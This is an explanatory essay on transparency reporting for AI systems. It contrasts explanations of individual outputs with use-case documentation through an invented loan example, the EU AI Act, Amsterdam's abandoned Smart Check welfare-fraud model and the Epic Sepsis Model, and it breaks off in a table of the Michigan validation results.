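# Transparency reporting and disclosure for AI systems: what is reported, to whom, and what it shows

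## Explaining an output and documenting a use of AI

Transparency reporting for artificial intelligence means telling outsiders what an AI system is for, what data went into it, how well it performs, where it is in use and what has gone wrong. It may be a notice to a job applicant, a fact sheet for a hospital, an entry in a public register or a confidential filing with a regulator. Much of it is still voluntary, but legislators in the European Union and in some US states and cities have made parts of it compulsory during the 2020s.

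People use "transparency" to mean both explaining an output and documenting a use case, two activities that have little in common. Explainability is the ability to say, in terms a person can follow, why a model gave a particular output for a particular input. A use case is one AI system put to one purpose in one setting, including the people and procedures around it. Use-case documentation records it from purpose through data, design and testing to deployment and monitoring. An explanation or a record becomes a disclosure when its holder gives it to someone outside the team.

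### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for an €8,000 loan to replace her car. The bank runs her details through a model that returns a score between 0 and 1,000. She scores 560, and the bank refuses her because it lends only to people who score 600 or more.

The average applicant at this bank scores 640. An explanation of one applicant's score accounts for the 80-point difference between it and that average.

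| Input | Her details | Points (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | 2 | −70 |
| Debt as a share of yearly income | 45% | −35 |
| Yearly income | €27,000 | −15 |
| Time at current address | 6 years | +10 |
| Length of credit history | 14 years | +30 |
| Total | | −80 |

With an average record of missed payments, she would have scored 630 and got the loan. If the model adds up points, as a traditional credit scorecard does, anyone with the scorecard can read these figures from it. Such figures can't be read directly from a large neural network, so engineers estimate the contributions, often by fitting a second, simpler model that imitates the first.

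The bank's documentation of the same use case has no line about her. It might look like this.

| Stage | Entry in the bank's record (invented) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The bank adopted the score to cut decision time from four days to one hour. It covers personal loans up to €15,000 and excludes mortgages. |
| Data | 180,000 loans that the bank made between 2017 and 2022. People whom the bank turned down in those years are missing. Borrowers under 25 make up 4% of the records but 11% of current applicants. |
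| Design choices | "Default" means a payment 90 days late. The credit committee chose a cut-off of 600 to keep expected defaults at 4%. The developers left out postcodes because they tracked ethnic origin. |
| Tests by group | Among past borrowers who repaid in full, 9% of those aged 25 or over score below 600. For those under 25 the share is 17%. |
| Human review | A loan officer looks at every score from 550 to 599. Last year officers reversed 120 of 6,000 refusals. |
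| Deployment | In use at all branches since March 2025, and since June 2025 on a price-comparison site where applicants type in their own income. |
| Monitoring | In October the bank found that one credit bureau's data feed had counted some missed payments twice. The fault lasted three months and affected 1,100 applicants. |
| Complaints | 310 last year. The bank upheld 45, of which 30 concerned the double counting. |

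With the explanation, and without the record, the applicant can find out:

- which of her details counted most against her;
- whether the bank held the right facts about her (she may know that she missed one payment and not two);
- roughly what would have to change before she passes 600.

With the record, and without any explanation, a reader can find out:

- whether anyone tested the score on younger borrowers, and with what result;
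- who chose 600, and for what reason;
- how often a loan officer overturns a refusal, which here is 2% of the time;
- whether the bank now uses the score on people unlike those in its data;
- how many others the double counting affected.

The bank could explain each refusal accurately and still, among applicants who would have repaid, turn away young people at nearly twice the rate of older ones. No single explanation would reveal this, because the pattern exists only across many cases. Age is not an input, but length of credit history has much the same effect, since few 22-year-olds have a long one. The record has the opposite weakness, because a regulator could read all of it and still not know whether this applicant was one of the 1,100.

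### How NIST, the OECD and the NTIA define the terms

Official bodies draw the boundaries between these terms differently. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary risk framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses transparency for "what happened" in a system, explainability for "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability for "why" it did so and what the result means to the user. NIST defines transparency broadly, covering everything from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system and when. It also warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

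The applicant's table of points fits partly under NIST's "how" and partly under its "why". NIST also suggests handling poor explainability by describing how a system functions, in terms that suit the reader's role and skill. Such a general description is closer to documentation than to an explanation of one person's score.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, combines both ideas in one principle, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. It first covers disclosing that AI is in use, then how people develop, train, operate and deploy a system. For the OECD, explainability means enabling affected people to understand how an outcome came about, so that they can challenge it. The OECD also asks for plain information on the sources of data behind a decision, where this is feasible and useful. For the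 loan, those sources could be the applicant's own payment history, the 180,000 old loans, or both.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, uses a third vocabulary. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024) keeps NIST's three terms but limits transparency to communicating what the system did, and it lists information about an organisation's own processes and governance separately. The three schemes differ in how they would classify the committee's choice of 600 as the cut-off. NIST would classify it as transparency. The OECD could classify it as transparency, as part of how the bank deployed the score, or as explainability, as part of the logic that led to the refusal. NTIA would probably classify it as governance information.

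NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) describes some conventional forms of documentation. A datasheet records why and how the data behind a model was collected, what it contains and which uses suit it. A model card sets out the model's intended uses, predictable unintended uses, and test results for different groups and settings. A system card covers a whole system, often made up of several models working together, and can show step by step how an input leads to a ranking or a prediction.

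Developers who publish these documents mostly decide what goes in them. Meta's 2023 card for its LLaMA language model gave the percentage of training data from each source, but the card for Llama 2, a few months later, mentioned little more than a new mix of public data. NTIA complained that such differences make systems hard to compare and leave readers unable to tell whether a developer is withholding information or doesn't have it. It considered standard, regular disclosure more useful for accountability than whatever a company chooses to release. Better model cards would still lack some facts about how a system is used. If the bank had bought its score from a vendor, the vendor's card could not contain the 2% reversal rate or the 310 complaints, because the reversals and complaints happen at the bank.

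### Both duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though its duties begin to apply in stages. Its rules on explanation and documentation are in separate chapters and meant for different readers. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses in this class, including credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes in its account of the latest changes.

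The duty to document a system falls mainly on its developer, which EU law calls the provider. A bank that builds its own score is both provider and deployer. The developer must draw up technical documentation covering the sources of training data, the system's architecture and general logic, validation and testing, and the limits of its performance. Authorities can demand this file, but the applicant cannot. The developer also gives the deployer instructions for use, which describe accuracy, known limitations, human oversight measures and necessary maintenance. Finally, the developer must register the system in an EU database. The entry is public but gives little detail. It includes the intended purpose, the countries where the system is on the market and a copy of the instructions.

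The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on the European Commission's help site, reproduces the AI Act's provision on explaining decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision about a person on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. They then have a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". A loan applicant, for example, would ask the bank rather than the bank's software supplier.

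It is hard to say how much of this applies today. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force. It postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of developers and deployers. These sections apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including loans, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. The legislators said they postponed the sections because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

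The requirements for technical documentation and instructions for use therefore do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 86 and the registration duty are in other parts of the Act, and the amendment does not list them among the postponed provisions. It is unclear whether the applicant could rely on Article 86 now, because the right exists only for high-risk systems and the rules that make a system high-risk do not yet apply.

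If the bank puts its score into service before the December 2027 date, the Act applies to the bank as an operator of a high-risk system only once the score's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2030. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, firms with fewer than 750 employees and a yearly turnover of up to €150 million may now also use a simplified form of technical documentation. Developers who conclude that their Annex III system poses no significant risk must still register it, but with a shorter entry.

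An older EU law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may help the refused borrower more. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already grant the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

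The leading case on the GDPR right began with a credit check much like the one in the invented example. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) describes how a woman wanted a phone contract, but a company's algorithm rated her financially unreliable. The company refused to explain the rating, citing trade secrets among other defences. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to explain, in concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had used to produce her actual profile.

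BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, wants explanations under Article 86 to do more than list factors. It thinks a proper explanation should let people notice if the system had learned from biased data, had not been validated, or lacked effective human oversight, so that they could complain to an authority under Article 85 of the Act. The explanation would then have to include much of the documentation. The wish is understandable, since the applicant has no access to the technical file, but the Act's phrase "main elements of the decision" gives little basis for demanding test results by age group. BEUC itself asks the EU for guidelines to settle the point.

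### Recipients, and what they can do

What a disclosure can achieve depends on who receives it. The refused applicant can correct a wrong entry, apply elsewhere or complain. A consumer who has not yet applied can pick another lender. The loan officer can decide how much weight to give the score, as can a clinician with a patient's risk score. A bank or public agency buying a system can ask for better tests or decline to buy, provided the evidence arrives before it signs. Writers and artists whose work went into a training set can seek payment or go to court. A regulator can demand files, order changes and impose fines. Outside researchers and journalists can examine a system and publish what they find.

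NTIA gives the example of an employer that uses AI in hiring and needs to know whether the people in the training data resemble its own applicants. The developer also needs information from its customers, because it may know little about where they use the product and so may make inaccurate claims about it. NTIA distinguishes information that companies "push" out, such as reports and model cards, from information that outsiders "pull" from a system through their own access. It recommends a mix of the two, some of it compulsory.

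In their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied rules that oblige organisations to publish specific facts for a specific purpose, such as hygiene grades for restaurants. They called this approach "targeted transparency". In their account, disclosure changes behaviour through a chain of steps. An organisation discloses information; a recipient notices it, understands it and acts differently; and the organisation notices the change and improves what it does in response. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window fits this chain because diners see it when choosing where to eat, understand it immediately and can easily go elsewhere, and the owner notices the loss of custom.

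The bank's test by age group would face much greater obstacles. The bank might never release it, or might release only an average for all borrowers, which would hide the gap. If the bank did publish both figures, a 23-year-old applicant would have to find them, probably on a page that few people visit before applying for a loan, and work out that the 17% and 9% refer to people who had repaid in full. Even if she understood this, she might have no other lender, or every other lender might use a similar score. If some young applicants went elsewhere, the bank might not notice, or might be content to lose them. It could also respond by rewriting the notice without changing the score.

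A regulator can step in where individuals are too weak or too scattered to make the discloser respond, which is why BEUC wants people who receive an explanation to be able to complain to one. But several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would supervise certain AI systems when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the state of the Act after the 2026 amendments.

### Explanation as a shelter for secrecy

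Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada, writing while the AI Act was still a draft, made a sharper objection to relying on explanations. They argue that transparency originally meant visibility, with outsiders seeing documents, data or proceedings for themselves. An explanation is instead a form of what they call communication, in which the holder of the information describes what outsiders are not allowed to see, and so controls the account. The European Central Bank appealed to communication when it came under pressure to open up, arguing that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it.

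Explaining an AI system instead of giving access to it looks reasonable, because seeing a network with billions of parameters is not enough to understand it. A simplified account appears to solve this problem without requiring the company to open the model, and Busuioc and her colleagues think this convenience explains much of its appeal. Once an explanation counts as transparency, demands to see the system itself begin to look unnecessary, and companies gain a respectable reason to keep it secret.

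Their case rests partly on technical weaknesses of explanations. A second model that imitates the first is an approximation and may use different inputs or weigh the same ones differently. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has pointed out that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. Whoever builds the explanation also chooses what to compare the applicant with. The bank compared her with its average applicant, and missed payments came out as the main reason. Had it compared her with the average successful applicant, who scores 700 in this invented bank and carries little debt, the contributions might have been −80 for debt, −75 for missed payments, −20 for income, +10 for time at her address and +25 for credit history. These total −140 and give the same score of 560. Both explanations are correct, but the second makes debt the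 main reason. A bank that had, for example, counted some missed payments twice would have a motive to prefer the second. Researchers have also shown that owners can manipulate explanation models to hide bias from an auditor.

Busuioc and her colleagues argue that a slanted account harms more than the individual who receives it. Few citizens would read source code or test data, but journalists, academics and campaign groups would, and they act as "fire alarms" for parliaments and regulators. If these groups have only the company's explanations, they must guess how the system works. Busuioc and her colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax authorities used an algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Families who challenged it were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs.

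There are still serious reasons to keep some information confidential. Publishing the 180,000 loan records would expose the borrowers' finances. The OECD holds that transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, partly because they may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome. Companies and their advisers also worry about competitors and cheats. In comments to NTIA, the International Center for Law & Economics warned that a disclosure duty that exposed know-how could have a chilling effect, and the law firm DLA Piper warned that more transparent models are easier for bad actors to manipulate.

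Cheating is less of a worry than it sounds, at least for credit, because, as Rudin argues, a well-designed score rewards the behaviour that the lender wants. An applicant who "games" the score by paying off debt has become a better risk. Gaming does harm when an input is a poor proxy or when nobody checks it. For example, people type their own income into the comparison site, and the bank can fix this by asking for a payslip. Privacy and trade secrets are stronger reasons against disclosure, but they apply only to particular items. None of the eight entries in the bank's record requires it to publish a borrower's file or any code. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the loan records and perhaps the exact weights, but not the age test or the reversal rate.

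So the argument is a strong reason not to treat an explanation as a replacement for documentation, but a weaker reason to open every model to everyone. It also applies to documentation itself, because the bank writes its own record and chooses what to include. Until someone checks that record against evidence the bank does not control or select, it is a self-report, and the bank can make it flattering just as it can with an explanation. Busuioc and her colleagues made this complaint about the EU database, whose entries come from the developers themselves.

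They also criticised the draft Act for giving affected people neither a right to information nor a way to complain, but Articles 86 and 85 now provide for both. The European Union's 2026 amendments also spell out how bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation through the supervising authority. Unlike any applicant, that authority can examine training data and, under stricter conditions, source code, which allows a real check without publication. But its staff must keep what they learn confidential, so journalists and researchers cannot build on it. Busuioc and her colleagues expected such authorities to be short of money and expertise, and to rely mainly on developers' own incident reports when deciding where to look.

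## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: a project documented from purpose to abandonment

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam designed, tested and abandoned Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), a model that flagged welfare applications for investigators to examine more closely. The city both developed and deployed the model, and it documented almost every stage. Outsiders have rarely been able to study a public system in such detail. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of the systems governments use in employment and welfare.

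Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch daily Trouw investigated the project together and published their findings in June 2025. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) tells the project's history, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the statistics. The city's documents match these accounts in outline but differ on how well the model performed.

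### Purpose and design

Amsterdam's caseworkers check every welfare application for irregularities and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, gave to Guo and Geiger.

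The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It hoped to carry out fewer investigations and find real errors in more of them, without bias against vulnerable groups. Amsterdam had earlier used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. One internal document projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection, since people who receive too much have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

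The developers trained the new model on 3,400 past investigations. They gave it 15 features, including earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic origin.

The training data had two weaknesses that mattered later. City staff had decided which past cases were "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. If staff had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. The data also differed from the real caseload. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the people they dealt with.

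### How the model explained a score

The city chose a model type called an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions much as a traditional credit scorecard does. During training, the algorithm goes through the features one at a time, over and over, and at each step fits a very small decision tree to the errors that remain. It then merges all the trees for one feature into a single curve. The curve for addresses, for instance, gives the amount that two, three or four addresses add to a score or take away from it. Some versions also have curves for pairs of features. In the basic form, with 15 features, the risk score *p* follows from

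log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₁₅(*x*₁₅)

where each *f* is one curve and each *x* is the applicant's value for that feature.

Smart Check flagged applications with a risk score above 0.56, which in this formula means a sum above about 0.24. An invented applicant might start with a baseline of −0.10. Her three addresses add 0.35, an earlier benefit claim adds 0.20, her assets subtract 0.15 and the other twelve features together add 0.10. The sum is 0.40, her risk score is about 0.60, and the model flags her application. Without the 0.35 for her addresses, she would score 0.51 and the model would not flag her application.

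These figures come directly from the model's calculations, so Busuioc and her colleagues' criticism of explanations that only approximate a system does not apply. But the applicant cannot tell from the curve for addresses whether three addresses deserve that much weight, or whether investigators had looked harder at people who move often.

### The first bias tests

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four fairness measures.

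| Measure | Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, what share has nothing worth investigating? | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of those with nothing worth investigating, what share does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |

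The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures and Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate had more to do with efficiency than with harm to vulnerable people.

That choice could leave a disparity between the groups uncorrected. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch had nothing worth investigating. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of exactly 15%, the model would still have flagged 28% of those Dutch applicants (15 out of 53) and 37% of those non-Dutch applicants (15 out of 40).

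No adjustment can remove this conflict entirely. If two groups have the same flag rate and the same false discovery rate, they also have the same false positive share. A group's false positive rate is that share divided by its proportion of blameless people, so different proportions give different rates. So when the groups really differ in how often an application deserves investigation, only a model that never flags anyone wrongly can satisfy all four measures. Lighthouse Reports claims more broadly that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. This is roughly what happened in Amsterdam, but it isn't true of every model.

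### Correction by reweighting

The developers corrected the model by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the opposite among the remaining cases.

In a hypothetical example, investigators found errors in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as 0.875 of a case and each of the other 40 as about 1.19, the non-Western group has the equivalent of 52.5 cases with errors. Weighting the Western cases can raise that group's figure from 45 to 52.5 as well. The model is then less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with errors.

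After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. Lighthouse Reports confirmed this, though its account gives no percentages for the corrected results. The gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The difference between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested, also grew.

The city had meanwhile run the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which agencies seldom do before introducing a model. The next table shows which groups faced more wrongful flags at each stage, according to both accounts of the investigation.

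| Stage | Nationality | Sex | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women | No result given |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%; non-Western applicants, almost twofold | Men, by 14% | Full-time parents |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference | Men, as before | Full-time parents, by a wider margin |
| Live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% | Applicants with children |

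### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city piloted Smart Check on real applications in 2023, after closing the nationality gap and measuring a 20% gain in accuracy over caseworkers in internal tests. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's documents give an April start. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

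The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, though it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many people because half the cases in its training data were investigation-worthy, which led it to overestimate how common such cases were, and that raising the threshold above 0.56 could have fixed this. It found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The new pattern matched the one the city had found among its caseworkers, but the cause remains unknown.

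Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. If the projected savings had been real, they would have covered this in under three months.

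The city's account of the pilot is more favorable than the journalists'. Its overview on Openresearch.amsterdam, the municipal research platform, describes a model that appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and a bias analysis that was inconclusive. The journalists' account is better supported, because Lighthouse published its data and code while the overview gives no figures. Neither side, however, had a clean comparison between the model and caseworkers. Guo and Geiger write that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model completely replaced the old screening during the pilot. The city's public description fits the Lighthouse version, since it has an employee checking applications after the model had labelled them. An employee who has already seen the label can't judge the application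 independently.

Accurate explanations of all 1,600 scores would have revealed almost none of this. A score's explanation includes neither the applicant's sex nor the result of the investigation, and both are needed to find that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. Someone had to compare the pilot with the previous year's tests to see that the bias had changed direction, and needed the caseworkers' old rate and the stated aim of reducing it to see that the model was flagging too many people.

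### Who received the information, and what they did with it

The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte, and all approved. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, did not. In late 2021 the developers gave the council a detailed presentation on the model's purpose, data, variables and bias analysis. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. The developers responded by dropping age and some other variables, but continued the project.

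Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, had been advising the city informally for nearly two years when he saw the plan in February 2023. He warned in a letter that correcting for migration background might leave the model unfair to women with a migration background, or to those women living in certain postcodes, and that these biases would be hard to detect. In November 2023 he recommended to officials and the city council that they end the project.

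The city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of development. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide. Members got a technical session and the final evaluation in early 2024, after the alderman had stopped the pilot. Nobody told them exactly what the project had cost.

Amsterdam described the system to the general public in an entry in the government's online Algorithm Register. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness* (a machine translation), lists the system's purpose, data sources, human review steps and impact assessments, and marks it "out of use". But it still contains the city's claims from before the pilot that the model judges applications better than staff and treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last edited the entry in September 2025,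 nearly two years after deciding to stop, but the entry does not explain that decision. A reader who relied on it alone could conclude that the system worked well and would not learn why the city abandoned it.

Journalists received far more. Lighthouse asked for code, documents and data in January 2023, and the city complied at once. In earlier investigations the newsroom had fought for over a year to get such material. Delay is still common in the Netherlands. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group that de Zwart once led, requested impact assessments from the ten largest Dutch municipalities, and eight missed the legal deadline. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* attributes Amsterdam's openness to officials' confidence at that point that they had built a fair system. To their credit, they kept cooperating when the results turned bad.

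Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests that officials ran on the real data. The city then returned totals of correct and incorrect flags for eight demographic groups, at three stages and for both versions of the model. This is how the journalists discovered the effect on parents.

Lighthouse Reports could not fully verify the results, because the city controlled the data and could in theory have made up the numbers. It saw no sign of that, and its results largely matched internal reports that the city had not published. But it found that the city couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions stayed the same.

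### Objections to the purpose

The Participation Council objected to the experiment itself, so removing a variable or adjusting a weight could not satisfy it. The council argued that processing everyone's personal data to find fraud was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

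City officials replied that investigations happen anyway. Bodaar wanted "a fair check only on the people we [really] thought needed to be checked". The register entry similarly argues that a more accurate model is more proportionate because it means fewer needless investigations. De Koning thought the council would never have supported the project, because its members were too afraid of another scandal. After the journalists published, a city spokesperson added that national law obliges municipalities to punish people who make mistakes, which leaves little room for local policy.

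Officials compared Smart Check with caseworkers who already flagged people, often wrongly. Their critics compared it with a welfare office that did not profile applicants at all, so they saw little gain in a less biased form of profiling. The officials' argument was reasonable as long as the model worked as they hoped, since sparing blameless applicants a home visit is a real benefit. That argument failed when the pilot produced more investigations, while the critics' objection would have applied even if the pilot had succeeded.

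The Participation Council could raise that objection because the city had set out what the model was for and whose data it would use. An explanation of a score would not have been enough, because it presupposes that applicants should be scored. Better remedies for individuals may not answer the objection either. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that, in research on benefit recipients, a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it. Bodaar has since told journalists that Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling in general because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

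### Seeing a system and having power over it

In *Seeing without knowing*, the media scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the common assumption that people who can see inside a system can also understand and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to Smart Check. They argue that disclosure achieves little unless someone can use the information and the people it exposes have something to lose, and that code and data offer only a snapshot of a system that changes over time. They recommend examining the whole arrangement of people, rules and software, not just the software.

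The Participation Council's experience supports their main point. Its members understood the project well enough to make a serious case against it 20 months before it ended. They had no veto, but they did get the list of variables shortened. De Zwart had expertise and access, but the pilot still went ahead. *Transparent to whom*, a paper on the same problem, concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. Amsterdam had such an audience more than a year before the pilot, but that audience lacked authority.

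The Amsterdam case also supports the warning about snapshots. An inspector who examined the reweighted model in early 2023, with full access to its code and training data, would have found the nationality gap nearly closed.

But the record mattered once it reached someone with the power to act on it. Groot Wassink later explained that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. He had something to lose from exposure, which is one of the conditions Ananny and Crawford set. The journalists' audit came out a year and a half later and had no part in the decision. The case therefore supports Ananny and Crawford's claim that seeing is not enough, but not the conclusion that seeing is useless. Without the pilot's error rates, the alderman would have had only the opinions of a project manager who wanted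 to continue and an adviser who wanted to stop.

### Were the caseworkers fairer?

When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on its caseworkers. Its own test had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told Guo and Geiger that this was also a decision to use a biased process. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old system was biased and said her group had always called it discriminatory.

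The documentation does not show whether the model or the caseworkers were fairer. The pilot included no independent comparison, and the answer would also depend on which of the four measures was used. More fundamentally, every error rate in the project depends on city staff's judgement of which applications deserved investigation. If staff are too quick to see a problem in applications from one group, wrongful flags against that group will be counted as correct, whether they came from the model or a caseworker.

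The city has also examined its caseworkers much less closely than its model. In December 2023, the city council asked how officials prevented human bias in handling benefit applications. In a 2024 draft reply, the City of Amsterdam cited a second employee's check of every decision, optional training on prejudice, and its practice of not recording applicants' religion or origin. The draft lists 301 complaints about how staff treated people between 2021 and 2023 but doesn't sort them by type. It contains no results from the Smart Check pilot, only a note about possibly adding a reference. Amsterdam promised a separate report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

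## Sepsis prediction in hospitals: what clinicians were told about a model

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors and nurses in hundreds of American hospitals used it for years. Its scores came with reasons, but they had little means of judging its accuracy. In Amsterdam, by contrast, a small group of officials, advisers and journalists could read a long record of another model.

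Sepsis accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Early signs such as fever and a fast pulse also occur in many other illnesses, so hospitals have looked for software that can identify sepsis sooner.

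### A score and its reasons

Epic Systems, which makes the model, also makes the electronic patient record used by 56% of US hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic built the first version of the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. If the score passes a threshold, staff receive an alert.

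Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. Like Amsterdam's model, it adds up a separate contribution from each input, such as heart rate, but each input has one fixed weight instead of a curve. "Penalized" means the fitting procedure discourages large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data.

Clinicians could see the score and the factors that had contributed most to it. Suppose a 68-year-old man recovering from hip surgery scores 9. The screen might list a heart rate of 118, a raised white blood cell count and a recent antibiotic order. Such a list can be exact because the model only adds up each factor's contribution. It is also useful at the bedside, since a nurse may know that the heart rate reading came just after physiotherapy, or a doctor may think the operation explains the raised white cell count.

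### The accuracy that Epic reported and the accuracy at Michigan

Epic reported in its own documents that the model had an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

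Two other measures depend on the alert threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the model raises an alert. Alert burden is the number of alerts staff must handle, often counted per sepsis case found.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a relevant diagnosis code plus signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) summarises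 the study.

The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of stays with sepsis. The next table shows the study's counts per 1,000 hospital stays. Some totals differ by one because of rounding.

| Per 1,000 stays | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 774 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

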